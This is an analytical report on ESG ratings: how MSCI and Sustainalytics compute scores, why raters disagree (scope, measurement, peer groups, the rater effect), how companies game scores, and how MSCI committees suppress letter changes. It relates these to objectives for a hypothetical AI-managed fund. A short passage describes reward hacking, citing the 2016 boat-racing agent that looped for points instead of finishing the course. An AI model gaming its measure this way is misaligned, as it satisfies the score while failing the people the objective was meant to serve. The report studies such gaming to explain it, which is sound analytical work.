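# ESG Rating Divergence and Greenwashing: What They Show About Gaming Social Measures, and What Follows for an AI-Managed Fund

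## What is an ESG rating, and what counts as gaming it?

An ESG rating is a score or letter grade that a commercial firm gives a company for its environmental, social and governance record, or for its risks in those areas. Environmental matters include carbon emissions and water use, social matters include workplace safety and the treatment of customers, and governance means how owners and boards control managers. The firms that produce the ratings, known as raters, include MSCI (a large supplier of stock indexes and data), Morningstar Sustainalytics, and the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), whose ratings were previously called Refinitiv and Asset4.

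ESG ratings are the largest attempt so far to put social goals into numbers that investors can optimise, so their history shows what people do to such numbers once money depends on them. That history is relevant to what would happen if an AI system in charge of most of an economy's capital were optimising the numbers.

### From criteria to a letter

MSCI publishes enough of its method for an outsider to follow the calculation. Its *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) lists 33 criteria, six on governance and 27 on environmental and social issues. MSCI assesses every company on all six governance criteria and on two to seven of the others, depending mostly on the industry. Each environmental or social criterion gets a raw score from 0 to 10 and a weight, which is its share of the overall rating. The six governance criteria together get one score and one weight.

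The raw score for an environmental or social risk combines two marks. Exposure measures how risky the company's line of business and locations are, and a high number is bad. Management measures what the company does about the risk, and a high number is good. The formula is:

raw score = 7 − (exposure − management)

Under MSCI's method, a company in a riskier business has to manage the risk better to get the same score. MSCI counts any risk exposure below 2 as 2 and limits scores to between 0 and 10.

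Take an invented paper maker, Tarn Mill, and suppose that only two environmental and social criteria apply to it.

| Criterion | Exposure | Management | Raw score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water stress | 6.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 30% | 1.56 |
| Health and safety | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 30% | 1.50 |
| Governance | – | – | 6.5 | 40% | 2.60 |
| Weighted average | | | | | 5.66 |

Tarn Mill's management mark for water starts at 5.5, the average of 6.0 for practices (policies, programmes, targets) and 5.0 for performance (measured results against its peers). The analysts then deduct 0.8 for a dispute with farmers downstream, which they judge moderate and no sign of deeper trouble. On safety, the mill earns 5.0 for practices, but it does not publish its injury rate, so MSCI gives it 3 out of 10 for performance and the average is 4.0. On governance, every company starts at 10, and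 Tarn Mill has lost 3.5 points for various failings.

MSCI then compares the mill with its industry peers. It sets a bottom and a top benchmark near the ends of the industry's range of scores, say 2.9 and 8.1, and converts the mill's 5.66 to a scale from 0 to 10 based on where it falls between them: 10 × (5.66 − 2.9) / (8.1 − 2.9) = 5.3. MSCI divides that scale into seven equal bands, from CCC at the bottom to AAA at the top. A 5.3 falls in the middle band, BBB.

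The mill's rating depends heavily on its peers. The same 5.66 would become 7.3, an AA, if the industry benchmarks were 2.0 and 7.0, but 3.3, a BB, if they were 4.0 and 9.0.

These are the 2024 rules. MSCI introduced a new version on 23 March 2026. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) lists the changes, which include separate weights for individual indicators within a criterion, a standard way of scoring measured performance, and new deductions for controversies. The core formula seems unchanged, since the illustrative figures in MSCI's (2026) presentation on the update still fit it. In MSCI's simulations, the switch changed the letter rating of about 37% of rated companies. MSCI attributed about 26 of those 37 percentage points to the new model and the rest to new data. The weights have also changed over the years. Corporate governance counted for 6% of the rating in the average industry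 before 2014 and 22% from 2015. Since 2020, a broader governance heading has had to count for at least a third.

Other raters calculate their scores differently. Morningstar Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) also starts from exposure and management, but it measures risk as an absolute amount, so a bank can be compared directly with an oil company. Lower scores are better. In its worked example, a company has 8.1 units of exposure on one issue. Sustainalytics treats 90% of that, or 7.3 units, as manageable, and credits the company with managing 31.9% of the manageable part, or 2.3 units. That leaves 5.8 units of unmanaged risk, which Sustainalytics adds to the totals from the other issues. LSEG has long given companies percentile ranks within their industry, while its newer product scores them on an absolute scale from 0 to 5.

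### Where the data come from, and who pays

Much of the information behind a grade comes from the company itself. MSCI uses financial filings and sustainability reports, government and academic data sets, and news searches. The government data often describe industries more than companies. For health and safety, MSCI uses official fatality statistics, which are 0.45 deaths per 1,000 employees in underground coal mining and 0.13 in surface mining, so every underground coal mine starts from the same figure regardless of how carefully it is run.

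The management half relies more on what the company chooses to disclose. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Process* (2022) counted 150 metrics for policies and programmes and 20 for performance. Those counts overstate the weight given to policies, because under the 2024 rules practices and performance usually counted for half each. Still, in the 2026 presentation's example of an electronics company, all ten indicators under the privacy and data security score are practices, such as the scope of the data protection policy and the frequency of audits. Actual problems lower the score through a deduction for controversies.

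Some raters send companies questionnaires. *Rate the Raters 2025* (ERM Sustainability Institute, 2025), a consultancy's survey of 386 corporate sustainability staff, distinguishes active raters, which need companies to supply data directly, from passive ones, which collect public information and invite the company to check it. CDP, S&P Global and EcoVadis are active. MSCI is passive and states that its ratings use only public information (MSCI, 2026). Companies cooperate mainly because investors or customers ask them to. In the ERM survey, 46% of respondents named investor demand as their most important reason for engaging with raters, and 23% named customers.

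MSCI licenses its ratings and indexes to investors, and earns part of its revenue from fees on the assets in funds linked to its indexes. Rated companies can also be customers. MSCI discloses in its notices that they may buy its research or run funds that it rates, and says it has taken steps to limit the conflict of interest.

Fund managers use the ratings to exclude companies or to tilt, which means holding more of the highly rated companies and less of the poorly rated ones. Index providers do the same when they build an ESG index, a list of shares in set proportions that a fund can copy. Funds are also graded, and according to MSCI's guide to its rating symbols (MSCI, 2026), a fund's grade is the weighted average of its holdings' grades and does not take the fund's investment strategy into account. So a fund can earn an AAA by buying shares in AAA-rated companies, without asking any of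 them to change.

### Risk to the company, or harm from it

MSCI rates companies on issues that "may result in financial losses or benefits to the company", a standard known as financial materiality. An AAA rating from MSCI is therefore not a claim that the company does very little harm. A company's impact is the change it causes for people or the environment. A factory that makes its neighbours ill has a bad impact even if it never loses money as a result, but under financial materiality the illness counts only to the extent that it is likely to lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

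MSCI's 2024 rules for controversies show the difference between measuring harm to society and measuring risk to the company. A "very severe" case lowered a company's management score by 5.0 points if analysts thought it revealed a structural problem that could hurt the company later, and by 3.0 points if they did not. Severity already measured the harm to society, so the extra 2.0 points reflected only the risk to the company. Analysts could also propose excluding a case once management had dealt with it and further risk to the company looked unlikely. MSCI sells a separate set of coloured flags that grade controversies by the harm they do.

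Ratings based on financial materiality still capture some harm. MSCI chooses the criteria for an industry partly by how much damage that industry does, and it gives the most weight to damage that is large and likely to affect companies financially within two years. A company directly involved in an ongoing, very severe controversy cannot hold an AAA rating. Sustainalytics explicitly assumes that the world is moving to a more sustainable economy, so companies that manage these risks well should be worth more in the long run. If that is right, companies that do more harm will often face more financial risk. But a company can do serious harm at little financial risk when the people it harms cannot sue, boycott or vote, and these are among the cases a social measure most needs to catch.

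Some raters try to measure both a company's effects on the world and the world's effects on the company. LSEG's newer scores use this approach, called "double materiality", according to A-Team Insight's *LSEG Rebuilds ESG Scoring From Scratch*.

### Four reasons a score can part from impact

If a company has a high rating but a bad impact, there are at least four possible explanations, and each requires different evidence.

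Raters may disagree because they define a good company differently. MSCI grades tobacco companies only against each other, so a well-run cigarette maker can get a high rating. A rater that scored companies by how many people their products kill would put the same firm at the bottom. Both ratings can be accurate. Applying both raters' rules to the same set of facts would show whether the rules differ, because any gap that remained would come from them and not from a disagreement about the facts. Azarmsa and Shapiro argue in *The Market for ESG Ratings* that this kind of disagreement can be useful, because two raters who study different things tell an investor more than two who study the same things.

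Bad measurement is a different problem. If two raters both try to measure Tarn Mill's injury rate, but one counts contractors and the other counts only employees, they agree on what safety is, but at least one has the wrong number. An outside record, such as the labour inspectorate's accident file, would show the correct rate. Across many companies, honest errors should also raise some scores and lower others. They should not all start to raise a company's score in the year its managers' bonuses come to depend on it.

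A rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. A company games the rating when it deliberately raises it by means that do not serve the goal. Suppose Tarn Mill hires a consultant, publishes a thorough safety policy, signs up to an industry standard and announces a target. Its mark for safety practices rises from 5.0 to 9.0, which lifts its raw safety score from 5.0 to 7.0 and its peer-adjusted score from 5.3 to 6.5. The mill is now rated A, although it has not added a guard to any machine. A company can also raise its score by withholding data. If the mill had the worst injury rate in its industry, publishing the figure would earn it 0 for performance, while withholding it would earn it 3.

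Raters make some kinds of gaming easy, for defensible reasons. One sample indicator published by Sustainalytics awards 100 points for a very strong environmental policy and 0 for having none. MSCI's public *ESG Industry Materiality Map* shows which criteria count in each industry. Before the 2026 update, MSCI (2025) promised rated companies a full list of the data points it meant to add, with definitions. Companies could hardly correct mistakes without that openness, but they can also use it to work out what to write. Raters score policies partly because measured results are often missing or impossible to compare, and a policy may well be the first step towards fewer injuries. So a rise in the score the year after a new policy is weak evidence of gaming by itself. A stronger sign is a score that rises on criteria a company can improve through its reporting, while the number of accidents recorded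 by the inspectorate stays flat for several years.

The last possibility is that the company's score is fine but the fund that owns its shares has misdescribed itself. For example, a fund's brochure might promise that analysts review every company's social and environmental record before buying, when they skip the review for a third of purchases. Ratings data would not reveal this, because the evidence is in the fund manager's own files, which usually only a regulator or a court can obtain.

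Greenwashing means making a company, product or fund appear more environmentally or socially sound than it is. It overlaps with gaming but is not the same thing. The fund in the example greenwashed by making a false statement, which did not affect anyone's score. Tarn Mill gamed its score, though its safety policy may contain no false statements. Differences of definition and honest errors are not greenwashing, but a marketing department can use them to greenwash by collecting five grades and advertising only the best one.

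### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about British monetary policy, where reliable statistical relationships broke down when the authorities tried to use them to set policy. The same applies to the safety policy. While nobody rewards it, a detailed policy is probably a fair sign of a safe mill, because few managers of dangerous mills would bother to write one. Once investors reward the policy, those managers write one too, and investors can no longer use it to identify the safe mills.

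The equivalent of gaming in machine learning is reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on the measure it is trained or graded on without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and never completed the course. This required no intention to cheat, because the training favoured whatever raised the score.

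### The AI fund

The AI-managed fund in this report is a hypothetical public fund that owns most of an economy's productive capital (factories, farmland, power stations, software). The AI system managing it would have an objective, which is a written or coded statement of what it should maximise. The simplest objective would be financial return.

The designers would have good reasons not to stop there. A fund that owns nearly everything does bear some harms that an ordinary shareholder can ignore. If its chemical works poisons a river, its fisheries lose money. But little or none of the harm from a child's asthma appears in any company's accounts. The fund can also increase its return at the public's expense. If it owns all the supermarkets, it can raise their prices, and if it owns most employers, it can hold down wages. Its own beneficiaries would bear the cost in both cases. There would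 also be few rival firms or outside investors, which restrain an ordinary company at least somewhat.

So the objective would need terms for things like health, pay and pollution. A rating built on financial materiality would be a poor choice for these terms, because it would mostly repeat what the return term already counts and miss the harms that never reach a balance sheet, which the terms were added to capture. The designers would need measures of impact, and they would have to account for a conflict of interest in the data. The fund would own the companies reporting it, and those companies would take instructions from the same AI system that the data were supposed to keep in check.

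## How far do ESG raters disagree, and why?

Raters often disagree about the same company in the same year. Chatterji, Durand and colleagues (2016), in *Do ratings of firms converge?*, compared six social ratings and found little agreement between them. They attributed this to raters choosing different things to measure and getting different results when they measure the same thing. But they had only a small part of the data behind each rating, so they could not work out how much each cause contributed.

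For *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) collected all 709 indicators behind six ratings: MSCI, Sustainalytics, S&P Global, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv (now LSEG) and KLD, an older data set that academics have used heavily and MSCI now owns. Their main analysis covers the 924 companies that all six assessed in 2014.

### The size of the disagreement

Berg and colleagues put the ratings on a common scale (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and calculated the correlation between each pair of raters. A correlation of 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. The correlations ran from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Raters agreed most about the environment (0.53 on average), less about social matters (0.42) and least about governance (0.30).

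At that level of agreement, it is hard to tell a leader from an average company. A score of +1.5 put a company in Sustainalytics' top 10%, but other raters placed some of those companies below average.

People usually compare ESG ratings with credit ratings, for which Berg and colleagues give a correlation of 99%. They meant this figure as an illustration and calculated it from a 1998 study's data by converting letter grades to whole numbers. A 2018 *Wall Street Journal* analysis, cited in *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026), found that one credit rating explained nearly 82% of the variation in another, while one ESG rating explained only 13%. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.91 and 0.36, so the contrast is probably a little smaller than the 99% suggests, but still very large. One reason is that a credit rating is about a single event, default, while no event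 settles whether a company was socially responsible.

The ESG correlations may also have changed since they were measured. Berg and colleagues got similar results with 2017 data, but Sustainalytics introduced a new rating in 2018 and MSCI changed its model in 2026.

### Splitting the gap between two raters

To find out where the disagreement came from, Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. For each company, they averaged a rater's indicators within a category to get a category score. They then used regression to estimate the weight each rater gives each category. A simple weighted sum of the category scores fit the real ratings well, explaining between 79% (MSCI) and 99% (KLD) of their variation.

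Two raters can differ in scope, when one covers a category that the other ignores (only three of the six raters had an indicator for taxes). They can also differ in measurement, when both cover a category but score the company differently on it, or in weight, when both cover it but count it for different shares of the total score.

Suppose that two invented raters, Alder and Birch, assess Tarn Mill, the paper maker from the previous section.

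| Category | Alder's score | Alder's weight | Birch's score | Birch's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | +1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Safety | +0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lobbying | +1.0 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Taxes | – | – | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Rating** | **+0.85** | | **−0.50** | |

The gap is 0.85 − (−0.50) = 1.35.

Scope comes first. Lobbying adds 0.20 to Alder's rating and taxes take 0.10 off Birch's, so scope accounts for 0.30 of the gap.

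Berg and colleagues isolate the effect of measurement by giving both raters the same weights on the categories they share, so that only their scores can differ. The weights come from fitting a single set to both raters' ratings at once. If the common weights are 0.4 for water and 0.4 for safety, measurement accounts for 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.00.

Weight is whatever remains, which here is 1.35 − 0.30 − 1.00 = 0.05.

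That is the split for one company. Across many companies the gaps are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and on this scale they average out to zero, so Berg and colleagues split the variance of the gaps instead. Here are Tarn Mill and three other invented companies:

| Company | Scope | Measurement | Weight | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn Mill | +0.30 | +1.00 | +0.05 | +1.35 |
| Second company | −0.60 | −0.40 | +0.05 | −0.95 |
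| Third company | +0.50 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| Fourth company | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.05 | −0.65 |

To get the share for measurement, multiply each company's measurement figure by its total gap, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared gaps:

(1.00 × 1.35 + 0.40 × 0.95 − 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.65) / (1.35² + 0.95² + 0.25² + 0.65²) = 1.94 / 3.21 = 60%

The same calculation gives 38% for scope and 1% for weight. A share can be negative if that component tends to narrow the gap.

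### What the real raters disagree about

Across the 15 pairs of real raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement on average, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

The share of disagreement that measurement explains varies a lot between pairs of raters. It is 79% for Moody's and Refinitiv, but only 17% for KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company and probably draw on similar data. MSCI is unusual because of its exposure scores. None of the other five ratings had similar indicators, so the method counts them as a difference in scope. Across the ten pairs that don't involve MSCI, measurement explains an average of 67% of the disagreement, scope 23% and weight 10%.

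The split also depends on how broadly the researchers draw the categories. When Berg and colleagues used 26 broader categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. If they had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had none in common, and all of the disagreement would have counted as scope. When they calculated the split by regression instead, scope mattered as much as measurement. The only consistent finding was that weights matter little, so ratings would still be far apart even if all raters agreed on how much water should count relative to safety.

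Some of the disagreement over measurement must be error. Public records show whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet raters' scores on this had a correlation of only 0.59. Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores on lobbying were negatively correlated, so companies that scored higher with one tended to score lower with the other.

But Berg and colleagues also count it as a measurement difference when one rater judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. These raters disagree about what good labour practices are, even though they use the same category, and neither has made a mistake. So 56% is closer to an upper limit on the share of divergence due to error than to an estimate of it. Their conclusion that the divergence reflects "a fundamental disagreement about the underlying data" goes a bit further than their method supports.

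### Peer groups

Raters with the same facts can also disagree because they compare a company with different peers. Most grade companies relative to their industry, but they define industries differently. Refinitiv puts British American Tobacco in food and beverages, while MSCI puts it in tobacco. S&P also has a tobacco industry, but in 2014 it contained nine companies, compared with 36 in MSCI's.

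Kim and colleagues compared four raters' scores for 1,742 companies from 2013 to 2019 and found that the raters disagreed persistently about whole industries. Random mistakes about individual companies are unlikely to explain this, because they should mostly cancel out in an industry average. The typical spread between raters was 0.23 standard deviations for industry averages, against 0.55 for individual companies within an industry. On environmental scores the two were closer, at 0.34 and 0.52. In metal mining, for example, MSCI's average score was −1.14 and S&P's was +0.12.

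To find out why, they rebuilt Refinitiv's and S&P's scores for direct carbon emissions from the raw figures, then removed the differences between the raters one at a time. At the start, 3.09% of the variation in scores came from particular raters favouring particular industries. That share fell to 1.00% when they applied the same scoring formula to both sets of data, and to 0.11% when they also used the same peer groups. The remaining 0.11% came from differences in the emissions figures themselves. By that reckoning, the formula accounted for about 68% of the industry-level disagreement, peer groups for 29% and the raw data for under 4%.

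The raw data accounted for more of the disagreement when the two raters reported different quantities. When one reported total emissions and the other reported emissions per unit of revenue, the raw data accounted for 40% of the disagreement and peer groups for 30%.

The test is good evidence that raters can have almost the same emissions figures and disagree about which companies are clean. Berg and colleagues' method would mostly count this disagreement as measurement, because it starts from scores that the raters have already adjusted for industry. The test does not show that peer groups cause 30% of all ESG disagreement. It covers two raters and mainly one subject, it looks only at disagreement about industries, and its rebuilt S&P scores had a correlation of just 0.74 with the real ones.

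### The rater effect

If a rater scores a company higher than other raters do in one category, it tends to do the same in other categories. This pattern, which Berg and colleagues call the rater effect and psychologists call the halo effect, accounts for part of the disagreement. The company and the category together explained 47% of the variation in category scores. Allowing each rater to have its own general opinion of each company raised that to 62%.

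They suggest a few causes but can't choose between them. Analysts may specialise in companies rather than subjects, so one impressed by Tarn Mill's safety record also looks kindly on its water use. Some raters refuse to give a good score on any question a company leaves blank, so a company that skips much of the questionnaire scores badly in every category, however well it behaves. Raters might also have commercial reasons to favour certain companies, which the next section looks at.

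Because of the rater effect, a rating built from a hundred indicators contains less independent information than it appears to. For S&P, a tenth of the categories were enough to explain 75% of the overall rating.

### More disclosure, more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. They studied 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, comparing Bloomberg's score for how much each company disclosed with how far MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters (then the owner of Asset4) disagreed about it. After countries or stock exchanges made ESG disclosure compulsory, disagreement about the affected companies also grew relative to disagreement about unaffected ones. That makes it less likely that the result just reflects the kind of company that chooses to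 disclose.

Their explanation is that raters fill in missing data in similar ways. If Tarn Mill doesn't publish its injury rate, several raters may agree because they all assume the rate is poor, or all assume it is average for the industry. Once the mill publishes a number, each rater has to decide whether the number is good. The raters then disagree more, even though they have more information than before.

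There are some reasons to be cautious about this result. Researchers who tried to reproduce it with American companies alone found no positive link. Christensen and colleagues also found that environmental and social ratings drove their result much more than governance ratings did, which they attributed to wider agreement on what good governance is. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Berg and colleagues' finding that raters agree least about governance.

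Raters disagreed most about the companies with the lowest average ratings, followed by those with the highest. This is awkward for fund managers, since those are the companies they want to exclude or buy.

### What competition does to raters

Raters also decide what to study according to what investors will pay for. Azarmsa and Shapiro model two raters that can each investigate one subject thoroughly or two subjects less thoroughly. If an investor will buy shares only after good news about both pollution and labour, a report on pollution alone is of little use to that investor. Each rater then has a reason to cover both subjects, even though investors would learn more if each rater studied a different one.

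ESG ratings can come to agree more while becoming less informative. This is most likely when investors care a great deal about ESG and so strongly demand information about it. Greenwashing makes the problem worse, because suspicious investors want good news on more subjects before they buy.

The model shows that this is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Berg and colleagues' data fit the model to some extent, as all six raters covered ten of the same categories, including water, supply chains and product safety. But in their data, at most 38% of the disagreement can count as useful specialisation, or 23% without MSCI, because that benefit comes only from differences in scope.

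### A greenwashing result that depended on the rater

Disagreement between raters also affects research on greenwashing. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) looked at 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industrials and utilities in 2023. They subtracted each company's score for actual emissions per unit of revenue from its score for environmental disclosure, with both scores measured relative to its sector. They treated a large positive gap as greenwashing, on the grounds that the company's disclosure was better than its emissions record.

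The first analysis used CDP's questionnaire-based climate score. Companies in a leading national share index, such as the FTSE 100 or the DAX, had gaps 0.78 points wider than those of other companies, where one point is a standard deviation of either score. This was the most clearly established effect in the model, and it seemed to confirm that prominent companies greenwash more.

When LSEG's environmental score replaced the CDP score and nothing else changed, the effect of index membership fell from 0.78 to 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two versions of the gap had a correlation of 0.54. Both versions subtract the same emissions figure from a disclosure score, so the two disclosure scores themselves presumably agreed even less.

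Companies that used more renewable energy had smaller gaps, and this was the one result that held with both scores (−0.31 with CDP and −0.26 with LSEG, for each standard deviation of renewable use). The fact that companies have to buy renewable energy may be part of the reason.

The study covers one year and two scores, and it can show only associations. "Greenwashing" is a harsh word for what it measures, since a company that reports high emissions fully and honestly can have a wide gap too. CDP and LSEG are also trying to measure somewhat different things, so the two results don't contradict each other. But anyone who saw only the CDP result would have concluded that big index companies greenwash more, and could not have known that the finding depended on the choice of score.

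### Does averaging recover a signal?

Three of the best-known critics of ESG ratings also defend them. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that investors should keep using several raters.

First, people legitimately disagree about what matters, and there may be no correct way to combine their views. Suppose one person's order of priority is climate, wages, wildlife; another's is wages, wildlife, climate; and a third's is wildlife, climate, wages. Two of the three prefer climate to wages, two prefer wages to wildlife, and two prefer wildlife to climate, so no single ranking can satisfy all three majorities.

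I think this argument justifies differences in scope and weight, and in indicators when raters have good reasons for their choices, but not disagreements over facts such as who chairs the board.

The other argument is statistical. Berg, Jay and colleagues treat each rating as true ESG performance plus noise. They predict one rater's scores from those of up to seven others, which keeps only what the raters have in common. The predicted scores are positively related to stock returns, and the relationship is more than twice as strong as it is with the original scores. The researchers estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of a rating.

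If each rater's noise is independent of the others', combining raters works very well. When a fraction *r* of the variation in each rating is signal, the fraction in an average of *n* ratings is:

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 40%, an average of six raters would be 80% signal. This is a strong argument that the ratings can be useful despite their low correlations.

But "signal" here means whatever the raters have in common, which need not be conduct. Raters read many of the same sustainability reports, so a company with a good report-writing team may impress all of them. Suppose that 25% of the variation in each rating reflects conduct, 15% reflects the polish of the company's reporting, and 60% is the rater's own noise. Averaging six raters cuts the noise to a sixth, so the variation in the average is 50% conduct, 30% polish and 20% noise. The average measures conduct much better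 than any one rating does, but the share due to polish has also doubled, and adding more raters of the same kind would never remove the effect of polish.

*Aggregate Confusion* warns that averaging ratings may be problematic because of the rater effect. Averaging should shrink a halo effect that is confined to one rater, but not one that all the raters share, perhaps because the company is famous or diligently fills in every questionnaire.

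Stock returns are a reasonable test of whether ratings contain financially useful information, but they can't show whether what the ratings have in common reflects companies' conduct or how well they present themselves. Returns could also be higher because money was flowing into highly rated shares, and a harmful company can be profitable. To test the ratings as a social measure, one would need to compare their average with outside records, such as the labour inspectorate's accident file.

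### Why disagreement is weak evidence of gaming

Raters use different categories, indicators and peer groups, which would produce a lot of disagreement even if every company reported honestly and none tailored its behavior to a rater's methodology. These results therefore don't show that companies are gaming their ratings.

Gaming can also make raters agree more. A safety policy like Tarn Mill's, which made no machine safer, would raise a company's score with every rater that gives credit for policies. Those raters' scores might move closer together while becoming less accurate.

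Raters seem to agree most about the things that a company can most easily change on paper. Their scores for environmental policy had an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy. The highest agreement that Berg and colleagues mention, 0.92, was on whether a company had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative that companies join by pledging to follow its principles. The published version of the Christensen paper (2022) also reports that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies. George Serafeim, who co-wrote that paper, writes in *ESG: Hyperboles and Reality* that ESG measurement has historically emphasised activities over outcomes. Finding out whether companies exploit this pattern to inflate their scores would require evidence about individual companies over time.

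### Should regulators make raters agree?

Berg and colleagues point out that when ESG raters disagree, companies get mixed messages about which improvements investors will reward, and so have less reason to make any. The disagreement also makes it harder for investors to compare companies, and a board that ties its chief executive's pay to one rating may see no improvement in the others.

The easiest way to make ratings agree would be to base them on policies and memberships, which are also the easiest things to game. *The Signal in the Noise* warns that standard ratings would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate, and would remove the incentive to find a better one. Now, a company that improves its score with one rater may not improve it with another. This discourages honest effort, but it also makes gaming less profitable, and a single official rating would remove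 that protection. Azarmsa and Shapiro add that common methods could stop raters from investigating different things.

High agreement wouldn't prove that the official rating was accurate, either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the big credit rating agencies agreed on top grades for a great many mortgage securities, and many of those later collapsed.

I think it is more promising to standardise what companies disclose and leave the ratings alone, as Berg, Jay and colleagues recommend. If every company counted injuries the same way and included its contractors, raters could still disagree about how much injuries matter, but they would be using the same number. The Christensen results suggest that ratings might not converge even then, which would be acceptable if the remaining disagreement were about values. Regulators could also require raters to publish their methods and report their scores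 under a common set of categories, which would at least make it easier to see what they disagree about.

The designers of an AI fund could not leave this disagreement unresolved, because the fund would have a single objective, which would have to set how much an injury counts against a tonne of carbon for every company. If that objective were a weighted sum, as ESG ratings roughly are, it would also allow trades that few people would accept. For example, *The Signal in the Noise* notes that one can calculate how much more carbon dioxide a company could emit and still keep the same overall score if it added one woman to its board.

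## Do raters change scores for reasons other than the firm's conduct?

Raters can disagree for honest reasons, such as using different categories or peer groups. But a single rater can also change a company's score when the company's conduct hasn't changed.

The most ordinary reason is that the rater changes its method. MSCI acquired KLD's ratings when it bought RiskMetrics, and in 2010 it changed how it collected and interpreted the data behind them. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors* (2025), some companies' scores rose or fell solely because of the new criteria. MSCI reports that at least 25% of its ratings change in a year. In the 2026 simulations, switching to its new model alone changed about as many.

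A better method should change some scores, so this isn't misconduct. But an upgrade may not reflect a change in the company's conduct, and a bonus tied to its letter rating can pay out because the rater changed its formula.

### Scores that stop at the line

MSCI can also depart from its own formula. *The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings*, a 2026 working paper by Florian Berg, Jess Cornaggia, Cristian Foroni and Francesco Tripoli, examines MSCI's monthly ratings of about 16,000 companies a year from 2014 to 2022. The university's summary, MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026), lists four situations in which an MSCI committee may review a rating:

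- the model proposes an upgrade to AAA or a downgrade to CCC
- the rating would move by two or more letters
- the analyst thinks the model's rating doesn't reflect the company's real situation
- the data are doubtful or incomplete

The researchers calculated the score each company would have received under MSCI's published rules alone and compared it with the score MSCI published. The published scores clustered just below the threshold for a higher letter rating and just above the threshold for a lower one, but the scores from before committee review did not.

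Tarn Mill's peer-adjusted score of 5.3 made it a BBB, the band from 4.29 to 5.71. Suppose new data would lift the mill to 5.8, an A, but the analyst doubts the data and the case goes to a committee. If the committee trims the score to 5.7, the mill stays at BBB. One such decision looks like ordinary caution, but across thousands of companies there is no reason for scores to gather at 5.7 and thin out at 5.8, because nothing about a company changes at 5.71 except its letter. The bunching suggests that committees chose the letter first and then a score to fit it.

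The researchers attribute this to investors, who pay for the ratings and dislike the cost of reshuffling their portfolios when letters change. MSCI's letters matter particularly here. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* found that, of five major ratings, only MSCI's could explain the holdings of American funds with an ESG mandate.

MSCI's committees also made larger adjustments when a company's rating would otherwise have differed from a competitor's, and smaller ones when raters disagreed about the company anyway. This could be herding, or both raters could be responding to the same facts. To distinguish the two, the researchers used another large rater that changed its method in 2020 and rewrote its past scores. (MIT Sloan doesn't name it, but the description fits Refinitiv.) MSCI's adjustments followed that rater's original scores, not the rewritten ones.

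MIT Sloan goes too far in saying this rules out raters responding in the same way to the same facts. The original scores also reflected what people knew at the time, while the rewritten ones came from a different method and possibly later data. Two raters reading the same company reports in 2016 could have changed their scores in the same direction without looking at each other's.

In the study, committees reassessed companies in 129,702 company-years, and the letter rating changed in only 24.3% of them. This is weak evidence that MSCI rarely lets ratings move, though MIT Sloan presents it that way. With 16,000 companies over nine years, 129,702 is about 90% of all company-years, so the reassessments can't have been limited to unusual cases. Most of those companies may have had no news big enough to change their letter. The percentage doesn't show how many letters would have changed without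 the committees, which is the comparison that matters.

Upgrades outnumbered downgrades 20,588 to 10,944. The researchers see a possible upward bias, though companies may also have improved or started publishing policies that MSCI rewards.

Shares fell by an average of 2.8% in the year after a downgrade went through, but showed no such fall after a committee suppressed one. The researchers estimate that a company worth $10 billion avoided a loss of $300 million to $400 million in the months after a suppressed downgrade. They conclude that investors were left holding overpriced shares. But the downgrades that committees let through may have been more serious, and selling by ESG funds may have caused part of the fall.

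### MSCI's reply

MSCI rejected the study in May 2026, making four points.

MSCI says the researchers could not fully reproduce its scores, because some parameters change during the year and the researchers did not account for a 2020 method update. This objection matters for the claim that committees caused the bunching, which depends on accurate pre-committee scores. Errors in reconstructing those scores would add noise, which could make a bunched distribution look smooth. But they can't explain the bunching in the published scores, because MSCI produced those itself.

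MSCI answers the accusation of copying by saying that its analysts have no access to competitors' ESG scores and that its ratings have among the lowest correlations with other raters'. If everyone on the committees also lacks access, that would rule out deliberate copying. The low correlations are much weaker evidence, because trimming some scores by 0.1 near a threshold would hardly affect a correlation across thousands of companies. Neither fact is relevant to the other accusation, that committees kept letter ratings stable for the sake of investors.

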